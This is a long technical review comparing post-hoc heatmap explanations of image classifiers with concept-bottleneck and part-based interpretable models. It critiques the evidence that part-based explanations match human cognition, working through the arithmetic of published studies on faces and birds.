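# Explanations from Concept-Based Models and from Post-Hoc Methods, Compared on Consistency with Human Cognition

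## The two kinds of explanation and what is being compared

Image classifiers built on neural networks assign a label to a picture, such as "Savannah sparrow" or "melanoma", by running its pixels through millions of arithmetic operations. People cannot read a reason for the label from those operations, so researchers in explainable artificial intelligence try to supply one in two ways. Some take a network that was trained without explanation in mind and compute an explanation afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. Others build an interpretable-by-design model, which computes its prediction from the same parts that it shows to the user, so its structure should explain the prediction.

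People who build by-design models often claim that the models' explanations are closer to human thinking. A birdwatcher tells two sparrows apart by a striped chest or the colour of an eyebrow. A model that computes its label from those same features seems to offer a reason the birdwatcher would recognise, whereas the usual post-hoc explanation is a heatmap over the photograph. The claim combines several differences between the two kinds of explanation that need separate tests, and these differences are easiest to see by looking at how each method works.

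### Making a heatmap

The most familiar post-hoc explanation is the heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, which is an image overlay showing which regions counted most for a prediction. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes a widely used method for producing heatmaps from convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters over an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers recording where the filter responded. Grad-CAM uses the last layer of feature maps, on the reasoning that late layers respond to things like object parts and still preserve their location.

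1. Pick a class $c$ and take the network's raw score for it, $y^c$.
2. For each cell of each feature map $A^k$, compute the gradient, meaning how fast the score would change if that cell's value rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over the whole map. The average is the map's weight, $\alpha_k^c$.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together, and set every negative cell to zero.

In symbols, with $a$ standing for each of a map's $Z$ cells in turn, and the maximum taken cell by cell:

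$$L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big), \qquad \text{where} \quad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{a \in A^k} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial a}$$

In an invented example, one map responds to streaky texture and has a weight of 0.6, while another responds to grass and has a weight of −0.2. A cell on the bird's breast where the maps have values of 2 and 1 gets 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.0, so the heatmap highlights it. A background cell where they have values of 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which is set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative cells because these probably belong to other classes, and without this step their heatmaps sometimes highlighted more than the target class. For the networks they used most, the heatmap is a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches over the photograph.

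Two other post-hoc methods appear often in this literature. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), greys out random patches of an image, records how the prediction changes, and fits a small linear model whose weights rank the patches. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), scores each feature by its average effect on the prediction over all possible orders of adding the features.

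### Predicting through named concepts

A concept, in this field, is a feature with a name people understand, such as "white throat". Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea for building such features into a network. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) makes its prediction in two steps:

$$y = f(g(x))$$

Here $g$ is a neural network that turns the image $x$ into a list of concept values, and $f$ is a much smaller model that turns the list into a label. The model is called a concept bottleneck because $f$ receives only the concept values. Training therefore requires images annotated with both concepts and labels. Koh and colleagues used 11,788 bird photographs with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and about 36,000 knee x-rays with ten clinical features that radiologists use to grade arthritis.

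Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a CBM with six concepts to distinguish Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows, which look similar. This smaller example uses three concepts and invented numbers to show the arithmetic. Each concept value runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Positive weights count towards Savannah and negative weights towards Le Conte's.

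| | Value from $g$ | Weight in $f$ | Contribution | Contribution after setting striped chest to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.1 | +3 | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| Warm eyebrow | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| White throat | 0.8 | +1 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Bias (a constant) | | | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| **Score** | | | **−0.3** | **2.4** |
| **Probability of Savannah** | | | **0.43** | **0.92** |

The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, converts the score $s$ into the probability. At 0.43, the model outputs Le Conte's. A user who sees stripes on the bird's chest will change the 0.1 in the top row to 1. The model then recomputes its label from the corrected list and outputs Savannah. This correction, called an intervention, changes neither the photograph nor the weights.

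Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones. On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The gain depends on how well the model's values match the real concepts. When they trained a version that put too little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, giving it the true values made its grades slightly worse. An intervention changes only a number inside the model, so when it flips a label, we learn about the model but little about arthritis or birds.

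A Grad-CAM heatmap of the same sparrow might highlight the breast and the head. The user could infer that those regions mattered, but not whether the stripes, the colour or the outline did, and would have no number to correct. Ribeiro and colleagues give a clearer example of this limit. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches can express the reason, because the tint covers the whole image.

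Unlike the table, the heatmap shows location. The table gives a value of 0.1 for "striped chest" without showing which pixels produced it, and $g$ is a deep network as opaque as any other. The weights fully explain the step from concepts to label, but they explain nothing about the step from pixels to concepts.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) also finds no consensus on whether heatmaps should address "why husky?" or "why husky and not shih-tzu?". The sparrow table addresses the second kind of question, since whatever counts for one species counts against the other, but a standard Grad-CAM map for "Savannah" uses only the Savannah score.

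### Two distinctions that are easy to merge

The heatmap and the table differ in two ways. The heatmap is post-hoc and highlights regions, while the table is by-design and uses named concepts. These are separate choices, and researchers have built all four combinations.

| | Explains with a heatmap | Explains with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **By design** | BagNet | Concept bottleneck model |
| **Post-hoc** | Grad-CAM | TCAV |

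BagNet labels an image by adding up evidence from small patches, so a map of that evidence shows the calculation itself. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) reviews methods including TCAV, which tests whether an already trained network's score for a class rises when its internal activations move in a direction that represents a named concept.

A heatmap can be either kind of explanation, as Grad-CAM and an earlier method, CAM, show. CAM works only on networks whose last steps average the feature maps and add up the averages with fixed weights. In such a network, the class score is the average of the heatmap's cells. Selvaraju and colleagues show that Grad-CAM recovers the same weights there, so the heatmap is an exact breakdown of the score before Grad-CAM sets the negative cells to zero. On other networks, Grad-CAM gives an approximation.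 Rebuilding one network to meet CAM's requirement raised the share of a standard set of test images it mislabelled from 30.4% to 33.4%.

If people prefer a CBM's explanations to Grad-CAM's, they may like the concepts and be indifferent to whether the model was designed around them. Testing the effect of the design requires keeping the explanation format fixed. Koh and colleagues came close to such a test when they fitted linear probes to read the same concepts from the internal activity of an ordinary trained network. The probes got about 9% of the bird attributes wrong, against 3% for the CBMs. Building the concepts into the model therefore improved concept accuracy even when both methods used the same concepts, but the comparison didn't measure what users thought of either explanation.

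*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes methods for converting a layer of an ordinary trained network into a concept bottleneck, in one case with only a small annotated sample. The converted network belongs with the by-design models, despite the "post-hoc" in the title, because its predictions pass through the concepts. Its explanations hold for its own predictions, but not necessarily for those of the original network.

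### Plausible, faithful, useful

"Good explanation", like "by design", is ambiguous. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers routinely conflate plausibility with faithfulness. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans. In studies of images, it usually means how closely the explanation matches the one a person would give, which is also what can be tested when an explanation is called "consistent with human cognition". Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed.

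Usefulness, meaning whether the explanation helps anyone do anything, is a separate criterion. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, reviewed fifteen earlier surveys and sorted the criteria by whether they concern the model, the explanation or the user. They put most weight on appropriate trust, their term for how well a user can tell the model's correct predictions from its wrong ones and act accordingly. Users can be satisfied with explanations without having appropriate trust, because they may still accept the model's wrong predictions.

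An explanation can easily be plausible but false. For example, a sparrow classifier might rely on the background because most of its training pictures of Savannah sparrows show dry grass. Its makers could add a separate text generator, trained on birdwatchers' notes, that prints "striped chest, white throat" next to the label. Birdwatchers would find this explanation plausible, but it would have nothing to do with how the classifier arrived at the label. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss generators of this kind, and they think a plausible but false explanation may be the worst case when, for example, a judge relies on a model's explanation of a defendant's risk of reoffending.

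Heatmaps, too, can look more sensible without the network relying much less on shortcuts, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) showed in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* with pictures of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds. They planted shortcuts in the training images, such as a coloured square in the corner that matched the correct label up to 95% of the time. They then trained networks with an added objective that pushed the heatmap towards the clothing. Objectives of this type raised the share of the heatmap on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer helped by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with everything but the clothing masked out raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in how sensible the heatmaps looked.

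An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model, or without being plausible to people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier that highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with meaningful highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model worked. An explanation can even be useful because it is implausible. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to separate doctors from nurses, and its heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which few people would offer as a reason. The network had learned this from a training set in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they rebalanced the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%.

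The Grad-CAM paper is unusual in containing a measurement of each property:

- For faithfulness, the researchers blanked out patches of an image, recorded how much the network's score changed, and compared the result with the heatmap. The rank correlation was 0.254, where the best earlier method reached 0.220.
- For plausibility, they compared heatmaps from a model that answers questions about pictures with records of where people looked to answer the same questions. The correlation was 0.136.
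- For usefulness, they showed 54 crowd workers explanations from a stronger and a weaker network that had made identical predictions. On a scale where +2 meant "clearly more reliable", a sharpened version of Grad-CAM led the workers to favour the stronger network by 1.27, against 1.00 with an older method.

Both correlations are stronger than the available alternatives but weak in absolute terms. They come from different networks and tasks, so the difference between them means little.

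Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to measure. Nobody can observe a model's "reasoning" directly, so researchers rely on proxies such as the blanking test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Some failures are still clear. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats the well-known point that a method explains nothing about a model if it gives the same explanation after the model's weights are scrambled. Asking people cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge whether an explanation is true of the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility, even when people are asked to rate faithfulness.

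*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats pursuing plausibility as an ethical problem, since a plausible explanation persuades people whether or not the model is right. That seems too strong when the explanation is also faithful, because matching people's own terms helps make it readable. But it is a fair warning about any study that measures only plausibility.

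### What each side can fairly claim

The argument for building the explanation into the model is that the explanation is then part of the computation and uses concepts that people use. Lundberg and Lee, whose method is post-hoc, concede the starting point when they write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", and the three sparrow weights are a simple model. In the knee x-rays, the concepts are the features radiologists use to assign the grade, so the designer did not have to guess them. A user who doubts the explanation can also change a concept's value and see what happens.

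The fact that an explanation is part of the model's computation supports its faithfulness but not its plausibility. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026), which concerns models that build their predictions directly from their own importance scores, notes that such a model could in principle give its features random-looking scores and stay just as accurate. Any resemblance to human thinking has to come from the concepts. Even the argument for faithfulness covers only the step from concepts to label, and it assumes that the concept values mean what their names say. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, report that this assumption can fail in accurate CBMs, either through leakage (concept values that carry extra information about the label) or because the values rest on the wrong part of the image. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable"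 as a claim that still needs proof, and applying the same tests to it as to any post-hoc method.

The argument for post-hoc methods is mostly practical. They work on existing models without retraining. LIME treats the model as a black box, so a user can compare quite different models with one tool. Post-hoc methods also don't reduce accuracy, whereas CBMs sometimes do. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, the ordinary network mislabelled 17.5% of the photographs, the best CBM 19.9%, and the CBMs that learned the concepts separately from the label about 24%. On the knee x-rays, however, the CBMs were slightly better than the ordinary network. Most important for the claim about human thinking, post-hoc methods can use concepts too, as TCAV does. Koh and colleagues reply that such methods fail when the network never learned the concept in question, and that finding a concept inside a network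 does not provide a clean way to change that concept alone. Both are good replies about faithfulness and what a user can do, but they leave open whether a by-design explanation is any closer to the one a person would give.

Researchers usually draw on psychology to link concept explanations to human cognition. Yeh and colleagues loosely describe concepts as groups of similar examples, and they motivate concept explanations by observing that people often reason with concepts. Researchers whose models work from the parts of an object use a more specific idea, the recognition-by-components theory that the psychologist Irving Biederman published in 1987. He proposed that people recognise an object by breaking its image into a few simple solid shapes, which he called geons, and noting how they fit together. For example, a mug and a bucket can both consist of a cylinder and a curved handle, but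 the handle is on the side of the mug and across the top of the bucket. With a few dozen geons and a handful of spatial relations, the theory can describe a very large number of objects.

The theory gives some reason to expect people to find explanations by parts natural, but less support for concepts like those in the sparrow example. Biederman mainly wanted to explain how people identify an object's general kind, chiefly from the shape of its edges. Stripes and eyebrow colour are surface details, and two species of sparrow have the same geons in the same arrangement. The theory is also about how people recognise objects, which happens fast and largely outside awareness, and the reasons they give afterwards may be quite different.

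## A classifier that divides images into parts, and the claim made for it

Biederman's theory that people recognise objects by their components suggests building a classifier that splits an image into parts, assesses each part, and combines the results. Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2021) did this for faces and birds in *Human-Understandable Decision Making for Visual Recognition*. They write that their design yields explanations "more consistent with human cognition". The comparison is with post-hoc methods and with models that output a sentence or a list of topics alongside the label. They also tested part of this claim with people.

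### From image positions to a label

The model starts with ResNet101, a standard convolutional network, which turns a photograph into a grid and describes each position $(h,w)$ by a list of numbers, $s_{hw}$. The model also learns $K$ lists of the same length, $c_1$ to $c_K$, one for each part. Zhou and colleagues call these lists concepts, but "part vectors" is a safer name because they have no meaning until someone looks at what they pick out. The model has six part vectors for faces and five for birds. Each training image has a label for the whole picture but none for parts such as a mouth or a wing.

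Each position is then shared out among the parts according to how close its numbers are to each part vector:

$$p^j_{hw} = \frac{\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|(s_{hw}-c_j)/\alpha_j\right\|^2\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|(s_{hw}-c_k)/\alpha_k\right\|^2\right)}$$

Here $p^j_{hw}$ is the share that goes to part $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is a learned number that sets how fast the share falls with distance. In an invented case with three parts, where the halved squared distances are 0.5, 2 and 3, the shares are 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. In the picture shown to the user, the software colours the position according to the part with the largest share. For the prediction, the model uses all the shares to average the features for each part, which gives one feature list $Z^j$ per part.

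Zhou and colleagues found that training on the labels alone did not produce meaningful parts, so they added a penalty for missing ones:

$$\ell_r = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left|\log\left(p(c_j \mid X_i)+\delta\right)\right|$$

The term $p(c_j \mid X_i)$ is the largest share that part $j$ gets at any location in image $i$, after slight blurring, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The penalty is about 0.1 for a part that peaks at 0.9 and 4.6 for one that peaks at 0.01. Training therefore pushes the model to find every part in every image, even when a part is hidden, such as a bird's legs behind a branch.

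Most of this method comes from *Interpretable and Accurate Fine-grained Recognition via Region Grouping* (Huang and Li, 2020). Huang and Li's version is more flexible because it lets a part be clearly present in some images and clearly absent from others, in proportions that the designer chooses. For birds and faces, they chose proportions close to "always present", whereas Zhou and colleagues assume that every part is always present.

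The second half of the model makes the prediction. Each part has its own small network, called an expert, which sees only that part's features and guesses the label. Another network, the gate, sees the features of all the parts and gives each expert a weight. The weights sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the guesses:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j\, f_j(Z^j)$$

The explanation consists of the coloured parts and their weights. In training the gate, Zhou and colleagues add one more penalty, which for each image is

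$$\frac{\gamma}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(w_j-\frac{1}{K}\right)^2$$

This pulls every weight towards an equal share, $1/K$, with a strength set by $\gamma$. It is meant to stop a single part from dominating.

An expert's contribution to the model's answer depends on its prediction as well as its weight, so the weight alone is easy to misread. Suppose three experts have to choose between "happy" and "surprised". The mouth expert has a weight of 0.5 and gives "happy" a probability of 0.9, the eye expert has a weight of 0.3 and gives it 0.4, and the cheek expert has a weight of 0.2 and gives it 0.5. The model's probability for "happy" is 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.67. A user who saw only the weights would not know that the cheek expert favours neither label, or that the eye expert favours "surprised" when the model's answer is "happy".

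### What it scored and which parts it weighted

The faces come from FER-2013, a collection of small greyscale photographs sorted into seven expressions. People classify about 65% of them correctly. The part-based model reached 73.67% accuracy, against 71.44% for an ordinary ResNet101. On the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues also used, it reached 86.66% against 85.02%, slightly below the 87.30% of a method built to tell similar species apart.

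The advantage on birds is doubtful. Huang and Li trained an ordinary ResNet101 on the same birds and got 87.7%, higher than both their own part-based model (87.3%) and Zhou and colleagues' model. So the 85.02% is probably a weak baseline. It is safer to conclude that dividing the image into parts reduced accuracy little, if at all. That is still a useful result, because some concept bottleneck models lose several points on these birds.

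Zhou and colleagues named the parts by looking at what each part vector had picked out. Some of the names are odd. On faces, the parts and their average weights were:

- mouth/eyebrow, 0.213
- nose/forehead, 0.191
- nasal bridge, 0.186
- eye, 0.154
- cheek, 0.144
- other parts, 0.112

On bird images, one of the five parts was "leg/tail/beak" and another was the background. Few people would group a face's mouth with its eyebrows, or a bird's legs with its tail and beak. The part vectors group positions where the network's features are similar, and nothing requires those groups to match the units that people use. This is a weakness because the case for the model rests on its parsing objects the way people do, although the parts do seem consistent from one image to the next.

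Zhou and colleagues tested the weights by removing parts from the model's input in order of weight. On faces, removing the top four cut accuracy from 73.67% to 17.47%, while keeping only those four gave 66.70%. On birds, removing the top three reduced accuracy to 3.26%, while keeping only the top two gave 79.84%. The parts with high weights carry most of the information. But the researchers report no other order of removal, and a model that loses four of its six parts would probably do badly whichever four they were. The bird result is stronger evidence, since two of the five parts recover most of the accuracy.

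These tests also assume that the features labeled "mouth" come from the mouth. In a deep convolutional network, each position in the late layers responds to a large area of the photograph, so mouth features can carry information about the eyes. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured this problem in vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. They took five existing classifiers that use parts or prototypes to explain their classifications and ran each explained region through the network alone. Accuracy on birds fell by 33 points for the two least affected models and from 82.5% to 0.7% for the most affected. The researchers acknowledge that some of the loss arises because the models had never seen isolated fragments, but retraining on fragments recovered only part of the lost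 accuracy.

They also checked whether the contribution claimed for a part predicted the effect of removing it. For the existing models, the rank correlation was at most 0.34. For their own model, IsoPartFormer, which processes each part separately from the start, it was 0.94, though in a version of the test that recomputed the parts after each removal, it fell from 0.93 to 0.62. As far as the published work shows, nobody has run the isolation test on the model of Zhou and colleagues, which uses a different kind of network. The results are still a good reason not to assume that part weights are faithful just because the model computes its label from them.

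### How much of the human look comes from the penalty

Zhou and colleagues trained the bird model with and without the penalty on uneven weights, and the average weights changed a lot:

| Part | With the penalty (γ = 1) | Without it (γ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Neck/crown | 0.330 | 0.504 |
| Back/wing | 0.246 | 0.228 |
| Belly/breast | 0.240 | 0.261 |
| Leg/tail/beak | 0.176 | 0.004 |
| Background | 0.008 | 0.002 |

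Without the penalty, the gate almost ignored legs, tails and beaks. Zhou and colleagues point out that this conflicts with how experts describe bird species, and they conclude that the penalty is necessary. That is a reasonable way to design a model. But if agreement with expert descriptions is a reason for keeping the penalty, it can't also count as independent evidence that the architecture resembles human thinking.

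The penalty does not fully explain the weights, because it pulls the background towards 0.2 just as hard as it pulls the legs, yet the background stayed below 0.01. The gate had evidently learned that the background was of little use. The labels seem not to have determined the weights for legs, tails and beaks. Computed from the average weights in the table, the penalty term is only about 0.035 for the untouched weights and 0.012 for the evened-out ones. This small difference was enough to raise one weight about forty-fold, which suggests that the model could classify birds about equally well with either set. The accuracy at $\gamma = 0$ would help to settle this, but Zhou and colleagues do not report it. They also give no weights at $\gamma = 0$ for faces, the images they used in their test with people.

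Huang and Li saw something similar with the penalty that makes parts appear. On a set of celebrity photographs, dropping it barely changed the accuracy of predicted attributes such as "smiling" (91.3% against 91.5%), but it made the parts noticeably less recognisable. When the researchers used the parts to predict the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth corners, the error rose from 8.4% to 12.3% of the distance between the eyes.

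Constraints also help ordinary networks, which have no experts, gate or part vectors, as we would expect if constraints account for much of the benefit. In *Spatial Action Unit Cues for Interpretable Deep Facial Expression Recognition*, Belharbi, Pedersoli and colleagues (2024) started from a codebook that lists the facial muscle movements in each expression. For every training photograph, they drew a map of where those movements should appear and trained the network to match its internal activity to the map. On one standard set of faces, the similarity between Grad-CAM heatmaps and these maps rose from 0.55 to 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match, and accuracy rose from 88.39% to 88.85%. On a second set, the similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.75.

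The gain is partly circular because the researchers scored the heatmaps against the same type of map they had trained the network to match. The networks may also still rely on mostly the same things as before, as in Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments. Even so, a part-based architecture is not the only way to get explanations that look more human.

### The test with people

Zhou and colleagues picked 60 test faces at random and asked 30 participants to rate the importance of the model's parts and to rank the parts by the importance they themselves would give them. The average importance rating was 4.21 out of 5. The researchers then counted how many of the participants' four highest-ranked parts were also among the model's top four. The average recall was 78.17%, or slightly more than three of the four. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a high level of consistency between the model and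 human judgement.

The rating is weak evidence about the model, because participants can answer the question just by looking at a face. Mouths, noses and eyes matter for reading an expression whether or not a classifier uses them. Parts cut out by hand would presumably have scored well too, but the study does not include this comparison.

The recall figure sounds much better than it is, because there were only six parts to choose from. Someone who picks four of the six at random will share $4 \times 4/6 = 2.67$ of them with the model on average, for a recall of 66.7%. Two sets of four drawn from six must overlap by at least two, so no participant could have scored below 50%:

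| Parts shared with the model's top four | Recall | Probability with random picks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 75% | 53% |
| 4 | 100% | 7% |

The participants did 11.5 points better than random, which is about a third of the way from random picking to perfect agreement.

Random picking is also too easy a standard, because one of the six options was "other parts". A participant might know only that this option is unlikely to matter, and pick four of the five named parts at random. The model's average weights rank "other parts" last and the cheek second to last, so this participant's recall would be 100% if they left out the cheek and 75% if they left out any other named part. The average is 80%, slightly above the real participants' 78%. The model's ranking will differ from its average on some faces, which would probably lower the 80% somewhat. But we would still expect people who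 agree with the model only that "other parts" can be ignored to score about 78%.

The size of the study doesn't help much with this problem. People probably agree with each other about which parts of a face matter, and if the model also ranks the parts similarly from face to face, then thousands of individual answers amount to a single comparison between two lists. Two unrelated lists would share at least three of their top four parts 60% of the time. A small change in the weights could also change the model's top four. The eye is included with an average weight of 0.154 and the cheek is excluded with 0.144, and both are close to the 0.167 that every part would get if the weights were equal.

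A better test would drop "other parts", compare the full ranking instead of the top four, and use more parts. With ten parts and a top three, for example, random picking would give an average recall of 30%, so real agreement could raise recall well above chance.

For birds, Zhou and colleagues compared the weights on a few example photographs with Wikipedia descriptions of the species, but ran no test with people. The description of the grasshopper sparrow, for example, mentions the crown, face, breast, belly and tail, and the model ranked neck/crown first and belly/breast second. This is an encouraging illustration, but only four parts cover the whole bird, so a description that mentions five features will match most of them whatever the model does.

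### The comparison with an ordinary network

The claim that explanations are *more* consistent with human cognition implies a comparison, but the participants saw no post-hoc explanation. Zhou and colleagues criticise post-hoc methods by citing work which found that small changes to an image can produce very different explanations. That finding concerns reliability and leaves open which kind of explanation people would find closer to their own.

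They could have tested this with material they already had:

1. Take the ordinary ResNet101 that they trained on the same faces.
2. Compute a Grad-CAM heatmap for its prediction on each of the 60 faces.
3. Lay the six parts over the heatmap and add up the heat inside each one.
4. Rank the parts by their totals, take the top four, and compute the recall against the rankings that the participants had already given.

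If the ordinary network also scored around 78%, the part-based design would have added nothing to plausibility on this measure, whereas a score close to 67% would give the claim much better support than it has now. Large parts collect more heat because of their size, so parts should also be ranked by average heat per unit of area. The heatmap has only 7 by 7 cells for this network and image size, so an eye and the bridge of the nose may fall in the same cell. Since the parts come from the model under test, a second run with hand-drawn parts would be fairer to the ordinary network.

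Summing a heatmap over parts is an established technique. *FaceX* (2024) uses it on face classifiers, with 19 regions such as hair and eyeglasses, to summarise what a network attends to across a whole dataset. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) based a benchmark, *FunnyBirds*, on it. They rendered 50 invented bird species from interchangeable beaks, eyes, wings, feet and tails, so they could redraw any bird without one part, such as its beak, and measure how much the classifier's score fell. They then checked whether an explanation ranked the five parts in the same order as these measured effects, and combined the result with other checks into an overall score.

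Among 24 combinations of explanation method and network, BagNet, a by-design model, had the best overall score, and a post-hoc method for vision transformers came second. ProtoPNet, a by-design model that compares parts of an image with stored patches from the training set, did poorly. *SIC* (2025), which introduces a newer by-design model, reports scores for the ranking of parts alone, from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no correlation with the measured effects. BagNet scored 0.76, the new model 0.72 and ProtoPNet 0.24. ProtoPNet's ranking was therefore negatively correlated with the measured effects, so being interpretable by design did not guarantee a correct ranking. Hesse and colleagues advise caution in comparing different types of explanation, because turning each type into part scores involves choices that may favour one of them.

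*Tell me why* (2025), which presents another by-design classifier, uses the same benchmark because it can score both kinds of explanation in one framework. But the benchmark compares explanations with the effect of removing a part from the model's input, so it measures faithfulness and uses no human rankings.

One study of ordinary networks compared their explanations with something closer to a human standard. In *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition*, Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues (2024) trained twelve networks on posed expressions and averaged their LIME heatmaps for each expression. They then compared the hottest areas with the facial regions that move in that expression, according to a coding system by the psychologists Wallace Friesen and Paul Ekman. On average, the two overlapped in only 25% of the total area they covered, and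 the best network reached 31%.

This 25% measures the overlap of areas on a face, while the 78% measures the overlap of two short lists and could not have fallen below 50%, so the two figures do not show that the part-based model is three times as humanlike. The coding system also describes which muscles move, and people judging an expression may look elsewhere. At the coarser level of whole facial parts, the heatmaps were plausible. The mouth was important for nearly every expression, the nose for disgust, and the eyes and mouth for surprise. An ordinary network that relies on mouths, noses and eyes could easily match three of a person's top four parts, so there is a real chance that it would have scored about as well as the part-based model if both had been tested that way.

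Newer part-based models have come near this comparison without making it. Tomczyk and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 33 people saw explanations of bird classifications from Grad-CAM and from three part-based models. The participants had to pick the bird's true species from four candidates and also predict what the model had answered:

| Explanation | Picked the true species | Predicted the model's answer |
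|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% |

Guessing would get the species right 25% of the time. Participants were better at predicting answers with two of the three part-based models than with Grad-CAM, and worse with the third. The only significant difference the researchers report is between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer. The results mildly favour explanation by parts, but the test measured usefulness in a small sample, and the researchers did not ask participants which parts they would have relied on themselves.

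In a test reported in *DisParQ* (2026), people rated how consistently a learned part captured the same piece of an object, then looked for that part among four regions of a new image. They found the right region 69% of the time and rated the parts as more consistent than those of two competing methods. Zhou and colleagues relied on their own inspection to judge what a learned part was. This test checks whether other people can tell, but not whether they would give those parts as reasons.

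Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) show in *AtomEx* that explaining a decision by parts does not require a part-based model. Their post-hoc method takes a trained vision transformer, learns which groups of image patches recur across pictures of a class, and fits a scorecard that approximates the network's decision. For "school bus", the groups include window rows, wheels, yellow panels and the road under the bus. Each group adds points if it covers enough of the picture, and a picture with at least five points is classified as a school bus. In one example, a bus gets 14 points and an ambulance gets 2, for its wheels. Over twenty randomly chosen classes, the scorecards agreed with the network 98.4% of the time, with equal weight given to pictures inside and outside the class, though most of the pictures outside the class were easy to reject.

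The researchers compared AtomEx with nine heatmap methods on how well each one located the object. It was competitive with most of them, though LeGrad was more precise. They say they have not shown that the scorecard recovers the network's actual mechanism, or that people can learn to use it. As in the work of Zhou and colleagues, the parts were named afterwards, by inspection. Such a method could finally allow by-design and post-hoc explanations to be compared in the same format. Participants would rank the parts, and both kinds of explanation would provide a ranking of the same parts.

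Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that more complex tasks may not fit the assumption of recognition by parts. Faces and birds suit it unusually well because almost every picture contains the same few parts in roughly the same arrangement. Huang and Li also tested their model on a collection of over 5,000 species, from plants to mammals, where eight part vectors had to represent leaves as well as legs. The model still classified these images better than an ordinary ResNet101, but it sometimes failed to group the pixels into sensible parts. Huang and Li suspect that using a single assumption about how often parts appear caused this.

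## What people read from heatmaps, and what added concepts change

Zhou and colleagues had people rank facial parts without showing them heatmaps. Other researchers have shown people heatmaps and tested what they could work out about the network. The best-known test comes from the paper that introduced TCAV, the post-hoc method that scores named concepts. That experiment tested people only on heatmaps, although a later review cites it as evidence that people do far better with concepts.

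### The caption experiment

Kim, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *TCAV*, wanted networks whose basis for classifying images they already knew. They wrote captions at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on versions of the set in which a random word replaced the right caption at different rates. These ranged from 0%, where every cab was captioned "cab", to 100%, where the captions were useless. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. The researchers then tested each network on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had been using the picture. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers some relied on the caption and others on the picture.

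Fifty crowd workers then used heatmaps to judge how important the picture and the caption were to a network. Each worker saw heatmaps for one network, trained with either 0% or 100% noise, and did six tasks covering the three classes and two heatmap methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the worker looked at four photographs with their heatmaps, rated the importance of the picture and the caption on separate 10-point scales, and rated their own confidence on a 5-point scale.

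The workers identified the more important source 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is arguably the more worrying result, because a user who misreads a heatmap but feels unsure will at least look for other evidence.

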